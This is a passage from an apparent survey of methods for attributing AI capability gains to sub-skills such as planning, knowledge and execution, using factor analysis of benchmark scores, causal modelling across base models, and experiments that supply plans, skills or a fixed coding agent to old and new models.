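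Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have reached a different figure from the same material. METR's assessment also gives no separate figures for the stages of model training, which would be the closest thing to a breakdown by causal path.

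The assessment still carries more weight than a developer's own statement. METR took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, and it had the right to disclose when a finding depended on redacted material. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

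Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. He distinguishes the compute that trains a finished model from the compute that researchers use to try out ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. One model he uses makes progress proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

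If AI makes both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up on a log scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's labour itself.

Both figures can be right because they measure different effects. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI's help, the compute is a mediator, and 80% is the total effect of that help while 44% is the part that doesn't run through compute. If Anthropic would have bought it anyway, the compute is a separate cause, and METR's figure is too high. In either case, a regulatory limit on research compute would block the path through compute, but AI's labour would still speed up research to some extent.

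## Statistical models fitted across many language models

Stage scores and transcripts describe one or two models at a time. Psychologists who study human abilities give many people many tests and infer a few underlying abilities from which scores rise and fall together. Researchers now do the same with language models, thousands of which have public scores on the same benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). If the method could isolate an ability such as planning, evaluators could treat it as a mediator and estimate how much of a rise in a dangerous capability score comes from gains in that ability.

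### Inferring an ability from a table of scores

The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A latent factor is a quantity that nobody measures directly but that would explain why the columns are correlated. The basic model is:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists a model's benchmark scores, f lists the model's values on a few factors, and e is whatever affects only one benchmark, such as confusing wording. L contains the loadings, the slopes from each factor to each benchmark.

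Suppose a single factor explains the correlations among three benchmarks, and all variables are standardized. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. If A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56, the square of A's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. A's loading is therefore 0.9, B's is 0.8, and C's is 0.7. With more benchmarks and factors, software searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations.

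An evaluator using a factor as a mediator would multiply the upgrade's effect on the factor by the slope from the factor to the dangerous capability score, as in Baron and Kenny's regressions. This is correct only if the factor causes the score, which correlations can't establish. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so planning and knowledge benchmarks will be correlated across models even if neither ability affects the other, and the analysis will find a strong common factor that is simply model size. This "general ability" factor then confounds the relationship between planning and the dangerous capability score, and no one could raise it except by building a larger model.

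### A general factor that follows model size

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that earlier studies made this mistake. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size (the number of adjustable values in the network). Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in scores. Model size explained a quarter of the differences between models on that factor.

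Ruan and colleagues (2024) aimed more to predict performance than to explain it. Their observational scaling laws reduce a model's benchmark scores to a few principal components, which are weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible, and use these to predict scores on harder tasks. In their data on 77 models, the first component captured about 80% of the variation. Principal components have no error term for individual benchmarks, so quirks of a test can end up in the components treated as abilities.

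Newer models show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. But the number of factors also depends on which models and tasks are included. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and split abilities that earlier studies had treated as one, such as "reasoning", into several.

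#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The average correlation between sub-tasks was 0.64. After he removed what model size alone predicted, it was still 0.48, so size explains only some of the tendency for scores to rise together.

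His structured capabilities model makes size a cause of the abilities, which in turn cause the scores:

f = w × log(size) + u

x = Lf + e

Each ability has its own slope w, and u is the part of the ability that size doesn't predict. Kearns also replaced the usual straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because a multiple-choice score can't go above 100% or, on average, much below the guessing rate c. He did this by converting each score s into log[(s − c) / (1 − s)] and adjusting the scale for each sub-task.

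He fitted the model with and without each change. RMSEA measures the mismatch between the correlations a model implies and those in the data, and by convention a value up to 0.10 is acceptable.

| Size included? | S-shaped curve? | RMSEA | Shares of common variance, largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Yes | No | 0.089 | – |
| No | Yes | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

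The straight line seems to have produced the dominant factor, because the factor disappears even in the third row, where the model has the curve but no information about size. Kearns instead concludes that including size shows the factor to be an illusion. Including size improved the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity, by about 3,300 points, so size clearly helps to predict the scores. But including it made little difference to which abilities the analysis found. Even in the first row, size explained only 47% of the differences on the dominant factor, and the rest came from other causes such as training data.

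The three large factors in the full model are easier to interpret than a single general factor. The first is strongest on counting and simple parsing, the second on sarcasm and common sense, and the third on puzzles that require tracking changes over several steps. The third appears mainly in the largest models and looks a little like context handling. Kearns says his model is purely observational and gives no rigorous basis for causal claims.

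#### Predicting a sub-task the model hasn't seen

A factor that represents a real ability should help predict performance on new tasks. Kearns left out each sub-task in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and fitted the relation between those abilities and scores on the left-out sub-task, using only the lowest 80% of its scores. He then predicted the top 20%, as a forecaster would predict stronger models' scores from those of weaker ones.

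| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Both sets of ability estimates predict far better than model size alone, which is good evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than size. The advantage of Kearns's model over principal components is much less certain. Its error was lower on 12 of the 19 sub-tasks, but one sub-task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). His test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Comparing them sub-task by sub-task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which isn't significant either.

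### A general factor that survives

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed how more than 4,000 models answered individual questions from all six benchmarks on the same leaderboard. They preferred a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. After they controlled for who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned, the general factor rose steadily with model size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors barely changed. A benchmark's scores can therefore rise with size mainly because of the general factor, with little improvement in the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. The clearest exception was MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, where larger models gained more than their general ability predicted.

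This result may be compatible with Kearns's, though the two seem to contradict each other. He allowed his factors to correlate, and all three of the large ones rise with model size. A general ability could appear in his model as a correlation between factors, while the bifactor model represents it as a separate factor.

In a hierarchical model, general ability affects answers only through the benchmark-specific abilities, which are mediators. In the bifactor model, general ability affects answers directly and is unrelated to the specific abilities. Hardy and colleagues fitted both models. Each had an RMSEA of 0.05, and their accuracy at ranking held-out answers was almost equal (0.94 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Data from thousands of language models therefore barely distinguish between general ability working entirely through specific abilities and not working through them at all.

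A good fit doesn't show that the factors measure what their names suggest, either. When the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, the more flexible models still fitted well. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a one-factor model fitted the leaderboard's benchmark scores acceptably only with five added correlations that the factor didn't explain.

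### Looking for causes between abilities

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find causal links between abilities. Its dataset covers more than 1,500 leaderboard models and six benchmarks. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. A base model is the network produced by the first and most expensive stage of training, and fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower set of examples.

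The base model is a common confounder. Suppose every version of base model P scores about 40 on a planning test and 20 on a cyber test, while every version of Q scores about 70 and 60. Among versions of the same base model, those that plan better do no better on the cyber test. A regression that pools all the versions will still estimate that each planning point adds about 1.3 cyber points, because Q scores higher on both tests. Jin and colleagues therefore look for causal links among versions of the same base model.

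#### How differences between base models help

The method, hierarchical component analysis, assumes that a few abilities, z, affect each other in a fixed order and that benchmark scores are weighted sums of them. For base model k:

z = Aₖz + independent influences

x = Gz

Aₖ contains the strengths of the links between abilities, which may differ between base models. The mixing matrix G, which turns abilities into benchmark scores, must be the same for all base models.

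A small example shows why several base models are useful. Let R be reasoning and M be maths. In versions of base model P, M = 0.5R + s, and in versions of base model Q, M = R + s, where s is anything that improves maths without affecting reasoning. Independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, recovers the independent influences from the scores, provided that they don't follow a bell curve. It finds R and M − 0.5R for P, and R and M − R for Q. R has the same formula in both, so reasoning comes first. If maths came first, M would appear by itself in both, but it does so in neither. With P alone, the researchers could just as well have defined the second ability as M − 0.5R, with no link from reasoning.

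With three abilities, the algorithm finds the formula that varies least across the base models, removes its contribution from the other formulas, and repeats the search. It tries every way of matching the influences across base models and keeps the matching that leaves them closest to independent. An inexactness score measures how much the influences still depend on each other, with zero meaning full independence.

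The researchers started with the eight most common base models. Five had similar patterns in their scores, and when the researchers dropped one of these, Qwen2-7B, the inexactness was only 0.04. The result therefore applies to four base models, which the researchers chose partly because a shared causal model fitted them.

#### The chain and what it implies

Of the three abilities, general problem-solving corresponds mostly to the benchmarks BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, instruction-following to IFEval, which checks whether answers obey stated rules, and advanced maths to the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The order is general problem-solving, then instruction-following, then advanced maths. The last column below gives the product of the two links through instruction-following.

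| Base model | General → instructions | Instructions → maths | General → maths, direct | General → maths, through instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 0.59 | −0.20 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | 0.54 | −0.22 | 0.92 |

Jin and colleagues prove that the data determine each ability only up to a mixture with the abilities before it in the chain, so the method doesn't support reading the table as a mediation analysis. That reading would mean that general ability improves maths almost entirely by making models better at following instructions, which is hard to believe of difficult maths problems.

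For Llama-3-8B, let G be general ability and I be instruction-following. Leaving out independent influences, maths = 0.06G + 0.27I. Suppose we define a new ability, I′ = I − 2.76G, which is instruction-following beyond what general ability predicts. The equation becomes maths = 0.81G + 0.27I′, and G has no effect on I′. Both versions fit the scores equally well, but the share of G's effect that runs through instruction-following is 93% in the first and zero in the second. The researchers chose the version in which each ability most closely resembles a single benchmark. This is reasonable for interpreting the abilities, but the size of the indirect effect then depends on a convention for defining them.

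The instruction-following ability is also partly a measure of maths, because its formula gives the MATH benchmark a weight of 0.77, compared with 0.93 for IFEval. Some of the link from instruction following to maths may therefore exist because both include maths scores.

#### Testing the chain

Jin and colleagues also tested experimentally whether better instruction-following would improve maths, by fine-tuning base models on IFEval's prompts with answers written by GPT-4. The third column below shows the predicted gain in maths, which is the gain on IFEval multiplied by the estimated link. These predictions are rough because they treat the ability as if it were the IFEval score.

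| Base model | Gain on IFEval (points) | Predicted gain in maths | Actual gain in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 10 | 3 |

Gemma-2-9B, which was not part of the causal model, gained 47 points on IFEval and lost one in maths. The researchers see the improvements as support for the link, which they attribute to the need to read maths problems carefully and format answers correctly. The Qwen results support a modest effect, but the Llama result doesn't. Training on a test's own prompts may also raise the score more than the ability it measures, which would make the predictions too high. The researchers also cite larger maths gains in general instruction-tuned models, but those models may have trained on maths.

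The chain depends on which models are included. When the researchers removed fine-tuned models that scored worse on average than their base, the link from instructions to maths became negative for both Llama models but stayed positive for both Qwen models. Selecting models by their results can itself distort the links. Adding two more base models changed the general ability into a trade-off between reasoning and more specialised skills, although the interpretation of the other two abilities stayed the same. In a separate analysis of maths exams, the method placed college maths before elementary maths.

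The leaderboard study by Hardy and colleagues offers some independent support. Among the tuning practices they examined, those associated with higher instruction-following scores, after accounting for general ability, were also associated with higher maths scores, and those associated with lower instruction-following scores with lower maths scores. A causal link would produce this pattern, but so would careful developers improving both skills.

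Comparing versions of one base model removes the confounding, but a major upgrade usually brings a new base model, and the links differ between base models. For example, instruction-following affects maths about twice as strongly in Qwen as in Llama. An evaluator who wants to know how much of an upgrade's gain came through instruction-following would still have to choose between the old model's slope and the new one's, as in the planning example.

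### Comparing what a task demands with what a model can do

Factor analysis describes a model's abilities relative to those of the other models in the table, so adding models can change the factors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the tasks. It introduces 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, rating each demand from 0 to 5 or above. A further rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

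For each demand, the researchers plot how a model's success rate falls as the level of that demand rises, and calculate an ability score from the curve. The scores form an ability profile that doesn't depend on how other models perform. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because its second ability, 2, is below the required 4. In their tests on 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step were stronger in logical and quantitative reasoning and in understanding other minds.

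The method could estimate the mixed cases that ordinary tests of an upgrade never show. Suppose the old model has reasoning at level 2 and knowledge at level 3, the new model has both at level 4, and a model solves a task whenever it meets both demands. The 100 tasks are as follows:

| Tasks | Reasoning demanded | Knowledge demanded | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | Both models |
| 30 | 4 | 3 | Any model with the new reasoning |
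| 10 | 2 | 4 | Any model with the new knowledge |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | Only a model with both |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | Neither model |

The old model solves 20 tasks and the new one solves 80. Better reasoning alone would add 30, better knowledge alone would add 10, and the remaining 20 need both improvements. An evaluator could calculate this breakdown with only two models, because the tasks provide the variation.

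Whether the answer would be right depends on the ratings. Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. They trained a simple program to predict success from the demands, and it predicted better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is strong evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. It doesn't show that raising one ability would produce the predicted gain, because a demand can predict failure just by occurring alongside the real obstacle. Benchmark Profiling tests for causal effects more directly by disabling abilities inside a model.

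A dangerous capability evaluation would also need different scales. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, lists the 16 cognitive and knowledge scales, and none of them is planning, tool use or recovery from mistakes. Evaluators could write rubrics for these, since the method allows new scales. But a cyber range is harder to rate than an exam question because its demands depend on the route the model takes, and a model that finds a shortcut may skip the step that made the task look difficult.

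### Too few independent models and dangerous tests

Thousands of leaderboard entries contain much less information than the same number of independent models would, because many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of the same few models. Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication. Suppose 1,500 models come equally from four families, and half of the variation in scores is between families. For estimating an average across language models in general, they provide about as much information as eight independent models. Comparisons within a family lose less information. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a statistical framework for evaluation results, accounts for this grouping with hierarchical models, which estimate variation at each level separately. This makes the error margins more accurate, but the small number of families still limits how precisely the average can be estimated.

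The public data also leave out the newest models. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped accepting entries in March 2025 because its benchmarks didn't measure the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models. Even within the leaderboard, the results are least stable for the top models, which are the ones evaluators most need to compare. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, only one of those originally in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% remained in the top tenth.

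These tables don't include dangerous capability scores, so the factors can't be used to explain what causes those scores. AISI could add its own results, but the effects of sub-skills would still be hard to separate because the sub-skills rise together with general ability. If planning and knowledge scores correlate at 0.95 across models, the margins of error on their separate effects are about three times as wide as if the two were unrelated. Thirty models would then give about as much precision as three with unrelated skills. Where every older model scores zero, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy, there is no variation in their results for any factor to explain.

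## Experiments that supply the plan or the knowledge

Statistical analyses depend on the combinations of skills that developers happened to build, but researchers can create new combinations by experiment. In the simplest experiment, they give the old and new AI models the same plan, facts or helper and measure how much of the gap between their scores remains. Because the researchers choose the plan, task difficulty can't influence it, and they don't need to assume cross-world independence.

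The remaining gap is a controlled direct effect, so its size depends on the plans supplied. In the planning example, if a helper writes both models' plans and a share q of those plans is sound, the old model succeeds on 0.5q of tasks and the new model succeeds on 0.9q, so the gap is 0.4q.

| Share of the helper's plans that are sound | Old model | New model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
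| 40% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| All | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Without a helper, the gap is 0.52. Perfect plans reduce it to 0.40, but the 0.12 reduction is not necessarily the part of the gap that better planning produced, and it matches neither of the indirect effects (0.20 and 0.36). A useless helper would remove the whole gap without explaining any of it.

Supplying a plan can also widen the gap between two models' scores. Suppose both models write sound plans for 40% of tasks and differ only in execution. The gap is 0.16 without help and 0.40 with perfect plans, because better execution raises the score only when the plan is sound.

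The conclusion is much stronger if the gap vanishes at every value of the mediator. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of choosing steps, all using the same language model, on questions that required following a chain of linked facts. The method that looked ahead before choosing did better than the others on long chains. All three did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and failed when the forced step was tempting but wrong. The advantage of looking ahead must therefore have come mostly from better first steps.

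### Execution with the plan and the knowledge supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) supplied the model with both the plan and the knowledge for a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running sum and reports the new total. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary is the knowledge, so the researchers count any mistake as a failure of execution.

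The first tests covered models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. The larger models kept the sum correct for many more turns, although even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. This gap between large and small models is a direct effect with plan and knowledge both held at their best values, and a one-turn test would have missed most of it.

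#### The formula for horizon length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
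|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon when accuracy is close to perfect. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point to the score on a single-step test but lengthens the horizon by 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains on short benchmarks are compatible with rapid growth in the length of tasks models can complete. Evaluators who measure execution with a short quiz would therefore find almost no improvement and could wrongly credit a large rise on long tasks to planning.

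#### Errors that breed errors

The formula assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and no recovery from mistakes. A horizon of 15 turns at 50% success corresponds to a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn, well below Qwen3-32B's near-perfect accuracy on its first turns. The model's accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. The researchers checked each update against the model's own previous total, whether or not that total was right, so failed runs dropping out can't explain the fall.

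The decline could occur because the conversation grows longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, but this loss almost disappeared in the largest models. Adding errors reduced accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning, and larger models were just as vulnerable to it. A model that makes fewer early mistakes therefore also avoids the later mistakes they would have caused.

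Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing a pattern, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns reduced the influence of those turns. Showing only the most recent turns also helped models without such reasoning. An upgrade that adds reasoning can therefore change how mistakes accumulate, as well as how often they occur.

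In a separate test, the researchers gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 432. If the formula held, their error rates per word would be about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, a difference of 0.04 percentage points.

The task measures a narrow kind of execution, close to what earlier sections called context handling. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but made mistakes when they also had to keep a running total. In a cyberattack or a laboratory protocol, a model can also abandon the supplied plan for a better one, or notice a mistake and repair it. The researchers also read published records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures on each benchmark resembled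 self-conditioning. These labels are subjective, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how much it matters in practice.

### Holding the coding fixed in research tasks

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) holds execution fixed and lets the design of experiments vary. The benchmark has eight machine learning research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. Another agent called the Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job with the same Coder, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

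The main result is a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much computing time as the human baseline to reach the same score. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores regardless of how quickly the model reached them.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 |
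| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

With the coding held fixed, Opus 5.5 is about 19 times as efficient as Opus 4.5, but its final scores are only about three times as high. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Whether research ability is accelerating therefore depends on the measure.

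Better research skill may explain why GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. In *TasteVal*, GPT-6 Astra's multiplier is 2.7 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the same agent wrote the code for both. This is independent evidence that experimental skill improved between the two models, although the intervals overlap and the tasks are in machine learning. It doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra solved the range because of this improvement.

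A fixed helper is only useful for this purpose if it doesn't compensate for a weak model's designs. The Coder has instructions to reject experiments with missing details and not to suggest improvements. One monitor checks the Researcher's requests and another checks the Coder's reports. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether dividing the work reduced models' performance. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher and 0.80 when it did both jobs alone, so the division doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much.

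This check covered only one model, and the study reports no results with a different Coder. A much weaker Coder might fail on good and bad designs alike, which would shrink the gap between Researchers, just as unsound plans hide differences in execution. The results therefore describe the direct effect of an upgrade with coding held at the level of Opus 4.8. That effect includes the Researcher's knowledge of machine learning and its skill at planning experiments, but not its ability to choose a worthwhile problem, because the tasks supply one.

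On four tasks, the researchers also withheld the validation data and scoring function they normally supply, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with this feedback and 9.5 times as efficient without it. The feedback helped both models substantially but accounted for little of the gap between them, though four tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

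### Supplied procedures on longer tasks

Other researchers have written out procedures for tasks that models normally plan themselves. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) used hierarchical task networks, which break a job into ordered subtasks. For 43 travel requests, the first job was to choose a suitable outbound flight.

| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
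|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70b | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| GPT-oss 120b | 0% | 81.4% |

Two models that looked equally incapable without the procedure scored 28 points apart when given it. Part of the reason is that, without the procedure, GPT-oss tended to keep rereading its two instruction files, without taking notes, until it ran out of turns. Hsiao and colleagues say that for some tasks, adding a request for notes to the goal alleviates this problem. Their software also gives the model one subtask at a time and checks each before moving on, so the experiment supplied progress tracking and checking along with the plan.

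*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with "skills", which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material for a class of tasks. Automated checks and human reviewers screened out skills that gave away the answer to a particular task. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, supplying these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Two pairs of successive models ran in the same software, so the gap within each pair can be compared with and without skills.

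| Upgrade | Gap without skills | Gap with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 3.6 points | 1.0 point |
| MiniMax M2.7 to M3 | 11.6 points | 18.1 points |

The gap narrowed for Claude and widened for MiniMax. Each pass rate comes from 261 runs, and if those runs were independent, the standard error of a change in the gap would be about 6 points. Neither change is therefore clear evidence of a real difference. The average benefit of skills on these tasks is much more certain, but it probably overstates the benefit on a typical task, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

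Supplying knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. In *SkillsBench*, Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in one piece of agent software and 11.1 in another. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that, with the right skills available, agents did best when told to load them all. They did substantially worse when they could choose which to load, and worse still when irrelevant skills were mixed in. An experiment meant to hold knowledge fixed should therefore force both models to load it. If loading is optional, the remaining gap also reflects which model is better at finding the right skills.

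### Why a plan needs a sham

Supplying a plan also lengthens the prompt, which can itself affect performance. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) separated the effects of length and content in web development tasks by comparing a relevant skill with irrelevant text of the same length. The skill lowered Claude Sonnet's score by 4.2 points, 3.3 from the length and 0.9 from the content. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, almost all of the drop came from the content.

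Such differences between models would bias an estimate of the upgrade's effect. Suppose that in the planning example any added text lowers the old model's success rate by 10 percentage points and doesn't affect the new model. With perfect plans, their success rates would be 0.40 and 0.90, a gap of 0.50 instead of the true 0.40. A sham plan, which adds text but no useful guidance, can measure this error. It lowers the old model's rate from 0.20 to 0.10 and leaves the new model's at 0.72, so the gap grows from 0.52 to 0.62. Subtracting that extra 0.10 from 0.50 gives the correct gap of 0.40, provided that the sham's text hinders each model as much as the real plan's text does.

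Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, ran this kind of control on customer service tasks such as refunds and exchanges. In one condition, the agent received a plan written for the task. In another, it received words from the company's policy in random order, with the same word count and wrapper as the plan. In a third, it received no added text.

| Comparison | Difference in success rate (90% interval) |
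|---|---|
| Real plan against sham plan | +7.2 points (1.2 to 13.4) |
| Sham plan against no plan | +1.9 points (−3.5 to 7.1) |

The real plan helped, and the sham plan did no detectable harm. The benefit was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones, though this comparison was exploratory. The benefit also varied between models. Without a plan, Qwen and Kimi succeeded on 10% and 12% of tasks. Relative to the sham, the real plan raised Qwen's success rate by 13.3 points and lowered Kimi's by 1.5. If that difference is real, the two models differ in how well they can use a plan, which a test without a supplied plan would not show. However, none of the effects for single models is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

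Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the sham. Shuffled words are unreadable as well as uninformative, so some of the 7.2 points could come from receiving any coherent instructions. A well-written plan for a different task would match the real plans more closely. The study also has no record of what the plans' author could see while writing them. If the author had the reference solutions, the plans may contain answers that no ordinary planner could have known.

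A coherent sham can itself lower scores, however. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) showed models solutions to unrelated problems before asking for an answer, and accuracy fell by 16.4 points. More than half of the wrong answers matched one of the irrelevant answers in the prompt, which suggests that the models copied them. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), one model attempted 30 tasks and succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with useful skills, and 20% with harmful skills written for the same purpose. Evaluators who use a coherent sham should also run both models with no added text, to check that the sham neither raises nor lowers scores.

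Without a sham, evaluators can also misread a null result, because a longer prompt may do harm that hides the benefit of useful content. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports data analysis pass rates of 68.3% with no skills, 67.5% with model-written skills, and 66.9% with irrelevant office-supply guidance of the same length. The longer prompt therefore did little harm, and there was little sign that the skills' content helped.

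### Hints in dangerous capability tests

Cybench, a 2024 set of 40 hacking-competition challenges from researchers at Stanford, can be run with or without help. In unguided mode the model receives only the challenge, and in guided mode it also receives intermediate questions that lead towards the solution. If a new model's lead over an old one disappears in guided mode, the old model could probably carry out the steps but not find them. However, the questions supply knowledge as well as a plan, because asking about one part of a program reveals that the part matters.

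Also in 2024, Google DeepMind tested models on tasks related to self-replication that the models mostly couldn't finish, and estimated how many bits of information a human expert would have to add for them to succeed. An expert who picks the best of eight actions proposed by the model supplies at most three bits, so ten such choices supply at most 30. This measure can separate models that all score zero. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been one hint or dozens of hints short of solving Zero Energy, and its success rate doesn't show which. But the total doesn't identify the missing sub-skill unless evaluators also record where the expert had to step in. Some steps also matter far more than others, so equal totals can reflect very different weaknesses.

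Newer tests give models more specific help, such as the list of database entries in the easy version of AISI's biology test. In *SkillsBench*, giving models written procedures raised their average pass rate on seven cybersecurity tasks from 29.5% to 48.4%. The models could evidently do more security work than their unaided scores indicated, although seven tasks are a small sample.

To explain why a new model scores higher than an old one, evaluators would have to give both models the same hints. For a security challenge, they might first supply knowledge by naming the vulnerable component, then a plan by outlining the steps, and then execution by providing working code for the hardest step. If the new model succeeds after the first hint and the old model only after the third, the old model had trouble with execution. It may not have needed the first two hints, but the evaluators can find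 out only by also testing it with the third hint alone.

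## Experiments that swap components between an old and a new model

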